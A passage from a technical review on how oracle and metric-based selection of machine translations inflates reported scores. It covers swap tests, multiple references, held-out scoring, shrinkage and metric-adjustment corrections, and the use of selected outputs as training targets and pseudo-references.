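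That fraction is probably too low. BLEURT seems to underrate the human translation, which makes its measured distance from the baseline too small and the apparent gain too large relative to that distance. If the true distance were 0.080 instead of 0.040, about a quarter of the gain would be real. The method also needs a human translation that is clearly better than the baseline. It can't be used for German–English, where the human translation was worse than beam search, though MBR decoding with BLEURT did reduce the penalty there from 0.345 to 0.272.

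#### When the metric rises and quality falls

In two other experiments by Freitag and colleagues, selection made the translations worse. In one, the QE reranking described earlier, professionals rated the translations COMET-QE-21 chose about a point lower than beam search output, although the average COMET-QE-21 score rose from 10.9 to 12.8.

A related metric would have hidden the problem. An earlier model, COMET-QE-20, scored the QE model's winners at 43.5, above both beam search (36.0) and a human translation (39.7). It gave almost the same score, 43.4, to the MBR output, which the professionals rated much higher. BLEURT would have revealed the problem, since its score for the QE model's winners fell from 0.716 to 0.631.

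The other failure is more worrying for the swap test because it shows that a positive cross-reference gain doesn't guarantee better translations. With the smaller translation model, MBR decoding still scored 0.008 higher than beam search on BLEURT. The human reference used to measure that gain had played no part in the selection, so agreement with a selection reference can't explain the gain. Yet professional ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55.

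The metric's errors may be largest among the bad candidates here, which the normal model doesn't allow for. The smaller model probably produced more bad candidates for BLEURT to overrate.

### When metrics disagree

BLEU fell by 8.9 points when BLEURT chose the English–German translations, even though the professionals found fewer errors. A researcher who relied on BLEU as a check would have rejected a real improvement. The translations BLEURT selected used less common wording, which matched fewer of the reference's words.

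*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* found the same disagreement with newer language models. A QE model picked the best of up to 1,024 candidates, and four bilingual raters scored 50 English–Japanese sentences for each size of translation model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rating rose from 44.7 for a single output to 67.4 for the best of 1,024. With the 72-billion-parameter model, it rose from 69.4 to 74.6, slightly above the human reference at 73.5. BLEU, averaged over six language pairs, stopped rising at about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly.

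For English–Icelandic, BLEU fell too, except with the largest model, while the learned metrics kept rising. This time the drop in BLEU reflected a real problem, as the selected translations often mixed in text from unrelated languages such as Chinese. Neither the QE model nor the learned metrics that used the reference detected this.

If BLEU falls while a learned metric rises, the translations may therefore be better but worded differently, or they may be nonsense that the learned metric scores highly. Reading a few dozen winners is usually enough to tell which. It isn't enough to judge smaller differences, such as the one between MetricX's winners and the greedy output.

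A second metric is most useful when it is unlikely to share the first one's errors. BLEURT and COMET were both trained on WMT's human ratings, so a gap in those ratings could affect both. Word-matching metrics have different weaknesses, so they are useful for flagging a suspect gain even though they measure quality poorly. Researchers call the distortion from selecting and evaluating with the same or related metrics "metric interference".

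### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give an example of an error that survives a change of reference. In one of their German sentences, a musician called Green left a band in 1970. MBR decoding with COMET chose, from 100 samples, a translation that said 1980. They noticed that COMET often chose a wrong number even when most of the samples had the right one.

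They then compared the numbers in all the winners with those in the source sentences and checked the mismatches by hand. This check confirmed that 4.4% of the numbers were wrong when BLEU chose the winners, 4.6% with chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words), 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on MQM ratings. In translations into German, COMET also selected more wrong names than the word-matching metrics did.

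A second reference can't expose the wrong year, because both translators will write 1970 and the COMET score will drop very little for 1980 under either reference. Amrhein and Sennrich measured this by changing one detail at a time in a translation and recording the drop in its COMET score. They made the same kinds of changes in each case, such as replacing one digit or letter, or the whole number or word.

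| What changed | Drop against two human references | Drop against 100 machine samples |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| A name | 0.123 | 0.068 |
| An ordinary noun | 0.360 | 0.232 |

COMET is more sensitive to every kind of change when it has human references, but the relative weakness hardly improves. Changing a number costs 19% as much as changing a noun with human references, compared with 16% with machine samples. (The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers altered the beam search output in the first case and a human translation in the second.)

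In another experiment, an oracle chose the sample closest to the two human references. The gap between COMET and the word-matching metrics shrank, but the samples COMET chose still contained more wrong numbers and names, especially compared with those chosen by chrF++. This is direct evidence that the weakness also affects oracle selection.

The researchers put wrong numbers or names into about 61,000 translations, lowered their ratings, and added them to COMET's 640,000 training examples. The retrained metric selected translations with fewer wrong numbers and names, but it still mostly did worse than the word-matching metrics.

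Numbers are easy to check separately. A short program can list the outputs whose numbers differ from those in the source, for both the winners and the baseline. It will raise some false alarms, for example when "3 pm" becomes "15:00" or "15" becomes "fifteen", so someone has to check the outputs it lists.

### From MBR winners to oracle winners

Freitag and colleagues had human judges rate the translations selected by MBR decoding and QE, but not those selected by the oracle. The ratings for MBR decoding are still informative about the oracle, because both methods used the same metric to select from the same pool. If BLEURT overrates a fluent mistranslation when the references are machine samples, it will probably also overrate it when the reference is human.

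For a rough estimate, suppose the same fraction of the gain is real for both methods. Scored against C, the MBR output gained 0.074 in BLEURT over beam search, and its penalty was 0.37 points lower. The winners selected with D gained 0.063 against C, so their penalty should be about 0.31 points lower than that of beam search, or 1.72, which is slightly worse than the 1.66 for MBR decoding. Yet an oracle that selects and evaluates with C scores 0.827, well above the 0.790 for MBR decoding. On this estimate, the oracle's winners are no better than the MBR output, although the oracle is supposed to reveal that output's shortcomings.

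The estimate could be too pessimistic. If a translation system usually misreads an idiom, most of its samples will contain the same mistake, and MBR decoding will favor a translation that contains it. A human reference doesn't have that mistake, so the oracle would tend to pick one of the few candidates that got the idiom right. The effect could be large for difficult sentences, where choosing a better translation matters most.

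But a candidate can also follow the reference closely and get one important detail wrong, as in the example with the wrong year. Scoring against a single reference might favor such a candidate because the rest of the sentence matches closely. Rating the oracle's winners in the released English–German pools alongside the existing MBR output would show which effect is stronger.

### Running a human evaluation

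In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their metric-based ranking might favor systems that select among candidate translations using QE reranking or MBR decoding, and said the official ranking would come from human evaluation. For the next year's competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate all the systems except obvious outliers, instead of dropping the weaker ones based on automatic scores.

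A human check on an oracle can be much smaller than a WMT evaluation:

1. Draw a random sample of inputs from the test set.
2. For each input, collect the oracle's winner, the baseline output, the MBR output and a human translation other than the selection reference.
3. Remove the labels and shuffle the order separately for each input.
4. Give all the outputs for one input to the same rater, who must know both languages.
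5. Show the rater the source sentence and the text around it, but no reference.
6. Calculate the difference between the winner and the baseline for each input, then average the differences and bootstrap over inputs.

Hiding the reference is especially important here. A rater who doesn't know German and is shown "He cancelled the appointment at short notice" as the correct answer may well mark "meeting" as an error, although the German allows it. The human evaluation would then reward agreement with the selection reference, which is part of what it is supposed to remove. A bilingual rater can check the source, but a visible reference may still influence their judgment. For the same reason, the human translation in the sample should come from a different translator than the selection reference. If the selection reference were among the outputs, raters would see the winner next to a very similar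 translation and might take the resemblance as a sign that both are right.

Using the same rater for all versions of a sentence cancels differences in strictness. If a rater who marks every awkward phrase rated the winners and one who marks only mistranslations rated the baseline, selection would seem to do harm. Kovacs and colleagues gave each rater every output for a source sentence, up to 15 of them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a version of this approach in which raters evaluate several translations at once, and WMT adopted contrastive ratings as the standard for judging metrics in 2026. Any references for that year's test set are corrected machine translations or automatically selected machine outputs, which makes human ratings more important.

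When the selected output is identical to the baseline, one rating is enough for both, and the difference is zero. These sentences should stay in the average, because leaving them out makes the gain from selection look larger than it is.

A few hundred sentences may not be enough to detect a moderate difference. In English–German, the ensemble reduced the penalty from 2.22 to 1.89, but this wasn't statistically significant with 400 sentences. Over all six language pairs, with 2,400 sentences, a smaller reduction of 0.25 points was clearly significant. So if a small study finds no significant difference between the winners and the baseline, the report should give the confidence interval, which may still include a worthwhile improvement.

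If raters judged only the sentences where the metric reports the largest gains, the results would exaggerate the average inflation, because the metric's errors are likely to be largest there. A separate sample of such sentences is still useful for finding out what the metric gets wrong. Amrhein and Sennrich first noticed the wrong numbers by reading the selected outputs.

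## Reducing the bias

Using more references during selection improves the choice of translations. Held-out scoring, shrinkage and metric adjustment make the reported score more accurate but don't change which translations are chosen.

### Several selection references

If several people have translated each sentence, a program can score every candidate against all the translations and keep the one with the highest average score. Averaging over K independent references divides the reference-specific variance by K. The table continues the example with 100 candidates and variances of 0.004 for quality, 0.002 for metric error and 0.004 for the reference-specific part.

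| Selection references | Gain on those references | Gain on a new reference | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.186 | 0.124 |
| Unlimited | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.129 |

The reported gain falls as the selected outputs get better, so a better oracle can have a lower score. Using four references achieves two thirds of the possible improvement on a new reference, which ranges from 0.150 to a limit of 0.194.

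A swap test with two references is enough to predict the effect of adding more. If the transfer ratio is $t$ with one selection reference, then with K it is

$$t_K = \frac{Kt}{1+(K-1)t}.$$

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. The rank test on the English–German pools gave a ratio of about 0.65 against a random candidate, which implies 0.79 for two references and 0.88 for four. A ratio of 0.9 requires six references if $t$ is 0.6, and 36 if $t$ is 0.2, the rough estimate for BLEU from the Chinese–English test by Och and colleagues.

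The English–Czech study *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* found a similar levelling off in how well metrics agree with human ratings. Agreement rose from 0.154 with the most useful single reference to 0.166 with the average over all four, even though one of the four was clearly worse. In a larger pool that included corrected versions of the four translations, agreement improved up to about seven references and then hardly changed. The corrected versions share much of their wording with the originals, so seven independent translations might have helped more.

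The main cost of adding references is translation. Adding three references for 1,002 sentences means paying for about 3,000 sentence translations, while computing the extra metric scores costs little. When the aim is to compare systems, more sentences can replace more references. The English–Czech study cites an older result that 3,000 sentences with one reference can be about as useful as 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven. In oracle selection, more sentences can't replace more references, because a longer test set measures the inflated average more precisely without reducing the inflation.

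#### Average or maximum

Some evaluations use a candidate's highest score over the references instead of its average, so a candidate can win by matching any one of them. In the invented example about the cancelled appointment, the three decent candidates tie when their scores are averaged over references A and B, but candidate 2 wins when the highest score is used, because it scores 0.95 against B.

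In the model, taking the maximum over four references keeps about half of the reference-specific variance, while averaging over them keeps a quarter. Selecting by the maximum therefore gains about 0.169 on a new reference, about as much as selecting by the average over two.

The maximum still has an advantage. If a sentence has two good translations with quite different structures, a candidate that closely follows one of them may be excellent, but averaging would penalize it for not resembling the other. An average can also favor a compromise that neither translator would have written. In the English–Czech study, the two methods agreed with human ratings almost equally well, at 0.166 for the average and 0.165 for the maximum. But those ratings were of ordinary system outputs. With hundreds of candidates to pick from, there are many more chances for one to score highest because it happens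 to match a reference.

#### Many imperfect references

MBR decoding averages over hundreds or thousands of machine references, which cost nothing to commission, but it inherits the mistakes that most of them share. Adding the one human reference to 1,000 samples would change very little, since it would have about a thousandth of the weight.

In *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2024) avoided most of the computation of plain MBR decoding by averaging the vectors that COMET produces for 1,024 samples and scoring each candidate once against the average. This cut the scoring time per sentence from 23.1 seconds to 1.1. Averaged over four translation directions, the BLEURT score fell only from 74.9 to 74.7, compared with 73.2 for beam search. When they used the average only to pick 20 finalists and then ran ordinary MBR scoring on those,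 the BLEURT score was again 74.9, and scoring took 1.5 seconds.

The shortcut doesn't work when BLEURT is the selector, because BLEURT encodes the candidate and the reference together and produces no separate vector for the reference. The shortcut also doesn't address mistakes that the samples share.

### Held-out scoring

A researcher with at least two references can hold one out of the selection and report only the score against that one. To use all the references, the researcher can hold out each in turn and average the results. With four references, each of the four rounds uses three to select outputs and the fourth to score both the selected outputs and the baseline.

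In the running example, this rotation would give an estimated gain of 0.176. Winners chosen with all four references would gain 0.180 on a new one. The estimate is slightly low because each round selects with only three references. Scoring the winners on the same four references used to choose them would give 0.210, a much larger error.

The round-robin oracle of Och and colleagues selects with one reference and scores with the other three. Compared with selecting on three and scoring on one, this makes the scores steadier but the selected outputs worse. It is the right design for measuring what a single-reference oracle can do, but it underestimates an oracle that uses all four references.

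With two references, rotation is the swap test. For the English–German pools, it would replace a reported BLEURT score of about 0.83 with about 0.78. It doesn't change the selected translations, including those that won by matching one translator's wording. Rotation also produces a different set of winners in each round, so the average score measures the selection procedure rather than any one set of translations. A researcher who needs a single set has to choose it with some or all of the references, and the rotated score is then only an estimate for that set.

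### Shrinking the gain

If only part of the test set has second references, the researcher can estimate the transfer ratio on that part and multiply the same-reference gain on the full set by it. In the running example, 0.251 × 0.60 gives about 0.150. This has an advantage over reporting the cross-reference gain from the small part alone, because the full set gives a more precise estimate of the same-reference gain and only the ratio has to come from the smaller sample.

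The ratio must come from the same metric, system, pool size and baseline, since each can change it. It also applies only to averages. Multiplying every candidate's lead by 0.60 keeps them in the same order, so shrinkage never changes the winner.

Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction in experiments with self-written instructions. Each run had 20 rounds, and in each round the best of four rewrites replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting messages from bank customers and solving grade-school math problems. They used the same questions for selection in every round and measured the real gains on 600 others.

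Their formula did well on average in the first round, when the program had not yet used the selection questions to make any choices. With 16 selection questions, it predicted that the gains of accepted rewrites would be overstated by 9.0 percentage points, and the actual figure was 9.1. With 64 questions, it predicted 3.8 points and the actual figure was 3.2. But predictions for individual combinations of model and task were far off. The formula predicted 5.9 points for one combination where the result was 1.9, and 7.0 for another where it was 12.9, each based on only four to six accepted rewrites. The predictions also needed typical effect sizes from earlier pilot runs, in which the researchers had scored every rewrite on a large question set.

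They then compared three ways to report the total gain after 19 rounds. The first was the gain on the selection questions. The second shrank each accepted rewrite's lead over its competitors, using a ratio estimated from the run's own records. This ratio was the share of the spread in the rewrites' scores that remained after subtracting the part that could be noise, given how much the rewrites disagreed from question to question. The third scored only the original and the current instruction on 64 fresh questions. Each cell of the table gives the average error, then the root mean square error (the typical size of a single error), in percentage points.

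| Reported gain | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| Shrunk | +0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| 64 fresh questions | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |

With 16 questions, shrinkage removed nearly all of the average error, but a single shrunk estimate was still typically off by 10.7 points, compared with an average real gain of 6.2. The average error was also small because errors in opposite directions cancelled, ranging from 8.5 points too low in one setting to 5.8 too high in another. These errors remain partly because chance error in the current instruction's score shifts the measured gains of all four rewrites together, and comparing the rewrites with each other can't detect that shift.

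Translation has the same problem if the baseline comes from outside the pool. Reference A may happen to suit the sampled translations better than it suits the beam search output, which makes every sample's lead over beam search too large. A swap test that scores the actual baseline against both references detects this error, which doesn't show up in a ratio calculated from correlations within the pool.

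When the selection set was small, fresh questions roughly halved the typical error that remained after shrinkage. They took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search had used. With 256 selection questions, both corrections made a single estimate less accurate, because the bias was already small and each correction added noise. For an oracle, the equivalent of fresh questions is a second translation of a random sample of sentences. It is worth having when selection relies on one reference, and matters less when selection already averages over many.

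These experiments also confirm that a more accurate reported score doesn't necessarily mean a better choice. Hu and Tang tried a stricter rule that picked the rewrite that scored best on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. The final instructions scored 1.6 points lower than with the simple rule, which could be chance. Using 256 selection questions instead of 16 raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 points to 24.2 in one task but made no clear difference in math.

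### Corrections for leaderboards

A leaderboard also uses the same data to pick the winner and to report its score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the resulting inflation by resampling the tasks. They draw a smaller set of tasks at random with replacement, rank the models on it, and measure how far the top model's score on this set exceeds its score on the full set. They average this excess over thousands of draws, scale it down to account for the full set's larger size, and subtract it from the leader's published score.

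The draws are deliberately small, about 270 tasks from a set of 500. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws 500, treats the observed gaps between closely matched models as real, although they are partly noise. Smaller draws add more noise, so nearly tied models change places more often, as they would on new tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the correction lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. To test the method, the researchers split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The correction reduced the average size of the error from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, the leader's average error was 1.41 points without correction, 0.21 with small draws and 0.46 with the ordinary bootstrap. A correction based on splitting the tasks in half reduced it to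 0.06, but its individual estimates varied more, so small draws typically came closer to the true score.

The method assumes that a fixed set of models all attempt the same tasks, and that the tasks are drawn independently from one population. Its proof also assumes that there are many tasks and that the models fall into groups of exact equals. Candidate pools don't fit these assumptions because each sentence has its own pool, so candidate 17 for one sentence is unrelated to candidate 17 for the next. Resampling the sentences would not help because each sentence keeps the same winner and score in every draw, so the estimated inflation would be exactly zero.

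To use the method inside a pool, a researcher would have to treat the references as the tasks. With one reference there is nothing to resample, and with four the theory gives little assurance because it relies on large samples. The method does work for a researcher who tries 20 selectors or sampling temperatures on one test set and reports the best score. This is a small leaderboard, so the method can correct its top score.

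*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a correction for systems tuned on a benchmark. The method freezes the list of finalists and splits a separate set of questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to decide how much weight each finalist gets and the other half to score them. It weights the finalists instead of picking a single winner because near-ties make the uncertainty hard to estimate. In a simulation, the method's intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner and at least 93.7% of the time with weights.

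At the published setting, the weights barely favor better candidates. Two finalists with accuracies of 35% and 25% would get weights of about 52% and 48%. In a candidate pool with a spread of 0.1, the result would be close to the average of the whole pool, although an oracle is meant to pick out the best candidate.

This also affects the comparison with ordinary reporting. On math questions, with one of two tuning methods, the winner's score averaged 3.1 points above the paper's benchmark value, but that value describes the weighted mixture, not the winner. When the researchers compared each method's estimate with its own target on fresh questions, the typical error was 0.22 points for the ordinary winner's score and 0.24 for the new method. In that setting, choosing among a few finalists with a separate set of questions caused little inflation to begin with.

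As with leaderboards, the theory requires many questions and the same finalists on every question. Oracle selection can still separate choosing from scoring, by choosing the output against some references and scoring it against others.

### Correcting the metric

References can't remove metric error, so another group of remedies compares the selecting metric with others. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied how selection distorts metric scores. For each sentence of a WMT test set, the study drew 20 candidates from a 7-billion-parameter translation model and chose among them by MBR decoding with one metric at a time. For English–Chinese, selecting with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8 and BLEURT from 72.9 to 72.6.

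They then looked at single sentences, using a larger version of the same translation model for comparison. When the improvement came from the larger model, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. When it came from selecting with COMET, the two metrics agreed for about 63%, and in most of the disagreements COMET rose and chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average.

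Selecting with BLEURT distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF in the same way but to a lesser extent, although COMET played no part in that selection. The researchers found a similar distortion between COMET and human scores, but the effect of selection is harder to isolate there because they compared a system that selects with COMET to GPT-4, and the two differ in many other ways.

#### How MINTADJUST works

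Their correction, MINTADJUST, estimates what COMET's score would have been if COMET had not chosen the translation:

1. Collect translations from a system that didn't use COMET to select or train.
2. Score each one with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, MetricX and two relatives of COMET.
3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
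4. Score the selected translations with the four other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

If COMET gives a winner a very high score but the other metrics give it ordinary scores, the predicted score will be ordinary too. The method requires no human ratings.

The researchers tested it on 11 language pairs from the 2024 WMT competition. One system had selected its translations with COMET, and automatic metrics ranked it first in every pair, but human raters did not. The researchers measured how well each metric agreed with the human comparisons between this system and its competitors, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the score also reflects whether the metric's confidence is appropriate.

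| Metric | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (used for selection) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST was no better than uncorrected COMET across all competitors, but slightly better against the strongest ones. The outside metrics did worse than COMET itself, so replacing the metric used for selection with a single other metric would not have helped.

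Other versions scored higher. The best one, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems, raised agreement over all competitors to 0.866. But Pombal and colleagues compared 18 versions on the same test data, so the best score is itself subject to the winner's curse. Versions that used only word- and character-matching metrics did much worse, at 0.60 to 0.65. The method therefore depends on learned metrics, and selection has distorted their scores too.

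Using it on oracle winners would raise two further difficulties. Most of the other metrics need a reference, and if they get the one used to select the winners, they will also reward matches with its wording, so they should get a second reference. And a random forest can't predict a score above the highest in its training data, so it may lower the scores of the most extreme winners simply because that data contains no scores as high.

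### Errors that all metrics share

In the running example, only two thirds of the gain on a new reference is real, however many references are used for selection (0.100 of 0.150 with one, and 0.129 of 0.194 with an unlimited number). Extra references raise the real gain, but they don't change this fraction. Held-out scoring, shrinkage by the transfer ratio and resampling all use the metric's own scores, so they don't correct its errors. MINTADJUST and ensembles of metrics can remove errors that some metrics make and others don't. None of these methods will lower the score of a fluent mistranslation that every learned metric rates highly.

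Removing that part requires human ratings, or a separate check for a known weakness such as wrong numbers. With ratings for a sample of winners and baseline outputs, a researcher can multiply the gain by the share that is real instead of by the transfer ratio, which in the running example turns 0.251 into 0.100. The difference may be much larger in practice. In the English–German test, the oracle's gain over beam search is still 0.063 BLEURT after applying the transfer ratio. If only an eighth to a quarter of that is real, as the ratings suggested for the MBR output's gain, the oracle's real gain was about 0.01 to 0.02.

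## What an oracle score and its winners can be used for

Researchers use oracle scores as upper limits on what selectors can achieve, and they train systems on the winning outputs. Some also turn selected machine outputs into new references. The harm from an inflated score depends on how it is used.

### An upper limit for selectors

*Oracle-based Training for Phrase-based Statistical Machine Translation* (Srivastava, Ma and Way, 2011) describes a system consisting only of oracle translations as an upper bound on any improvement from reranking. *Advancing Bangla Machine Translation Through Informal Datasets* (2025) picks the best of five candidates by sentence-level BLEU to get an "upper-bound translation quality estimate".

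If the metric averages over sentences, the oracle's score is an upper bound for any selector that chooses from the same pool and is scored against the same reference, because the oracle already has the top score for every sentence. The bound doesn't apply to other references or to human ratings. In the English–German test by Freitag and colleagues, MBR decoding beat the oracle's winners when both were scored against the other reference.

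Any statement about the remaining gap therefore depends on a choice that papers rarely mention. MBR decoding gained 0.074 BLEURT over beam search when scored against reference C.

| Oracle, scored against C | Gain over beam search | MBR's gain as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Selects with C | 0.111 | 67% |
| Selects with D | 0.063 | 117% |

For the same translations, a paper could truthfully say that MBR decoding "closes two thirds of the gap to the oracle" or that it "beats the oracle". The first claim suggests that better selectors are well worth building, and the second suggests that there is nothing left to gain. The earlier estimate, which used both references, lies between them, at nearly 90% of the gap.

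An inflated limit is still informative when it is low. In the English–German news test with 30 samples per sentence, the oracle beat beam search by only 0.8 METEOR points. No selector could have gained more from the same pool on the same reference, so a higher METEOR score required better candidates. A high oracle score doesn't show that better candidates are unnecessary, because the gain may come mostly from matching the reference's wording.

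Some researchers also count how often the system's first choice is the oracle's winner. This share can fall as lists get longer even when the first choices stay the same, because longer lists contain more candidates that might match the reference better. In a French–English test, Srivastava and colleagues found that the share fell from 36% of sentences with lists of 100 candidates to 21% with 500 and 16% with 1,000, and they called the trend alarming. The system's first choices were the same in all three cases, with a BLEU score of 32.47, while the oracle's score rose from 35.26 to 37.50.

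In one of their examples, the French sentence is a question containing "deux poids, deux mesures", and the reference is "Is this not a case of double standards?" The candidate "is there not here double standards?" scores 0.147, and "is there not a case of double standards here?" scores 0.563. The second is better English, but much of its lead comes from matching the reference's "a case of", which has no counterpart in the French.

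### Training targets

An oracle's winner is attractive as a training example because it is close to the human translation and the system can already produce it. That second property may make it easier to learn from than the human translation.

Researchers tried this well before neural translation. Phrase-based systems assembled translations from a table of phrase pairs, each a source phrase and a possible translation. In 2010, Penkale, Ma and colleagues, in *Accuracy-Based Scoring for Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation*, used oracle winners to find which pairs tended to occur in good translations. They trained a system on nine tenths of their Spanish–English text, had it translate the remaining tenth, and picked the winner from up to 5,000 candidates per sentence. They repeated this for each tenth, then scored each phrase pair by its average similarity to the wording the winners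 used for the same source words.

Adding this score to the system raised BLEU on a separate test set from 32.72 to 33.41, and three other metrics improved too. Deleting the 87% of phrase pairs that had no score still left a significant gain.

Srivastava and colleagues had less success with a simpler method. Their system ranked translations by a weighted combination of 14 features, such as how probable the English was. They calculated each feature's average for the oracle's winners and for the system's first choices, and shifted its weight by the difference. They used only about a third of the sentences, those where the winner was clearly ahead and the candidates varied enough. With lists of 500 candidates, METEOR rose from 61.80 to 62.00, but BLEU fell from 32.47 to 31.99, even though BLEU had selected the winners. The BLEU oracle for the same lists scored 36.80.

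The two methods differ too much for a clean comparison, but the amount of data may have mattered. Penkale and colleagues averaged over about a million sentences, while Srivastava and colleagues used a few hundred. A phrase pair that matches one translator's wording by luck in one sentence is unlikely to keep that advantage over many.

#### Luck and habits

The same reasoning helps predict what a system will learn from oracle winners. Many systems now train on preference pairs, each made up of a better and a worse output for the same input. In the running example with 100 candidates, the winner is truly better than a random candidate about 89% of the time, and better than the lowest-scoring candidate more than 99% of the time. Of two random candidates, the higher-scoring one is better only 72% of the time.

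Most of the labels would therefore be correct. But in that example, the winner's lead comes as much from matching the reference's wording as from quality, so training rewards both equally.

Whether this does lasting harm depends on how consistent the reference translators were. If one translator writes "appointment" and another "meeting", their choices are noise that largely averages out over a large training set. But if the translators always follow the source's word order or always use the formal word for "you", candidates that do the same will win repeatedly, and the system will learn the habit. Metric error works the same way. A metric that overrates long outputs does so on every input, so the system will learn to produce them.

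A company that wants its own terminology and house style should welcome winners that are close to its references. Someone training a general translation system would do better to use references from many translators with different habits.

*Better Literary Translation* (2026) keeps the highest-scoring version of each translation as a training target, and makes a preference pair from every two versions with different scores. This gives many more pairs, but when two scores are almost equal, the preference label is little better than chance.

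#### Recent uses

Some recent methods use a reference to judge whether an answer is correct while letting the model keep its own wording. *Post-training an LLM for RAG?* (2025) trains models to answer questions from retrieved documents. The model writes several answers, and a judge that can see the correct response picks the best one. The judge did poorly when comparing many answers at once, so the researchers used a knockout tournament. The winner becomes the training target, and a randomly chosen loser is the worse answer in the preference pair.

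*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) has a model write, for example, 32 answers per question and keeps those that match the known answer in meaning. These answers are much more predictable to the model than the dataset's own solutions. On a set of programming problems, their average perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, where 1 means perfect prediction) was 1.16, compared with 4.83 for the dataset's solutions. The paper limits the method to tasks whose answers a program or person can verify.

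*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a judge to use a reference on open-ended instructions. Under one prompt, the judge picked whichever of two answers was more similar to the reference. Under the other, it picked the answer that followed the instruction better, using the reference as a guide. Averaged over 11 language models acting as judges, agreement with human choices was 73.7% without a reference, 77.7% with the similarity prompt and 79.1% with the guide prompt, so similarity alone gave most of the benefit.

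They then trained two small models on references written by a stronger one, and had the small models judge their own answers with access to the references. On two benchmarks, average scores were 5.3 and 3.6 points higher after training on these judgements than after training on judgements made without references.

Even plain word matching can work better as a training reward than the theory might suggest. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight answers to each instruction and rewarded those with higher BLEU scores against the reference than the rest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 45.9 when trained with a reward model and 40.0 when trained directly on the references. On creative tasks, where rewarding similarity to one text should do the most harm, the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7 and the reward-model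 version scored 67.2.

A language model judged those benchmarks, but two people who compared 120 pairs of answers also rated the BLEU-trained model's answers at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. This fits the idea that one-off agreement with a reference averages out in training, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned habits a judge may not mind. The trained model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", a new habit that clearly didn't come from the references, since fewer than 1% of them contain the phrase.

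The quality of the reference made a large difference. BLEU agreed with people's preferences more than 72% of the time when the single reference came from one of the strongest models tested, but 60.9% of the time when it came from a very small model, which is worse than the 65.1% from always choosing the longer answer. Using five references raised agreement to 74.2%.

Another option is to score without a reference. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) scores its translation pairs with CometKiwi, a QE metric. This keeps the scores from favoring one translator's habits, but no human translation limits the metric's own errors.

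A researcher who has several references can also merge them. Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026), in *One Reference or Many?*, used language models to combine all the reviews of a scientific paper into one, and the five human captions of a photo into one. They trained models on a single reference, on all the references separately, or on the merged version. Human judges ranked the outputs of four models from 1 (best) to 4. For coverage of the reviewers' points, the model trained on merged reviews had an average rank of 1.70, and the others averaged between 2.51 and 2.98. For the overall quality of captions, the model trained on merged captions averaged 1.87, and the others between 2.64 and 2.82.

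Merged reviews have better coverage partly because they are longer and contain everyone's points. The caption result is more convincing, since judges there looked for accuracy and naturalness. Merging suits tasks where each reference adds information to the others. It wouldn't help with the cancelled appointment example, where "appointment" and "meeting" are alternatives and a translation needs only one of them.

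### New references

Selected outputs can also become references for evaluating other systems. The pseudo-references that Kanojia and colleagues built for WMT 2026 are the largest recent test of this. They selected outputs using QE metrics and no human reference, so this wasn't oracle selection, but it shows what can happen when other systems are judged against the outputs a metric scored highest.

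The first version of their selector chose among 80,063 candidate translations of 3,277 documents. The language identifier flagged 154 winners as being in the wrong language, but nine of these were Indonesian texts that it mistook for Malay. Besides choosing Russian texts for Kazakh, the selector chose wrong-language texts for 63 of the 198 Belarusian documents, and 50 of those texts were in Ukrainian.

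For one transcript of old film dialogue, the candidates were supposed to be in Kazakh, but a fluent Russian text scored best on all three metrics, so reweighting the metrics could not have rejected it. A second selector compared the top three candidates with one another, much as MBR decoding does, and still chose 87 wrong-language documents. When several candidates are in the same wrong language, they raise each other's scores in this comparison.

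#### Worse references from specialised models

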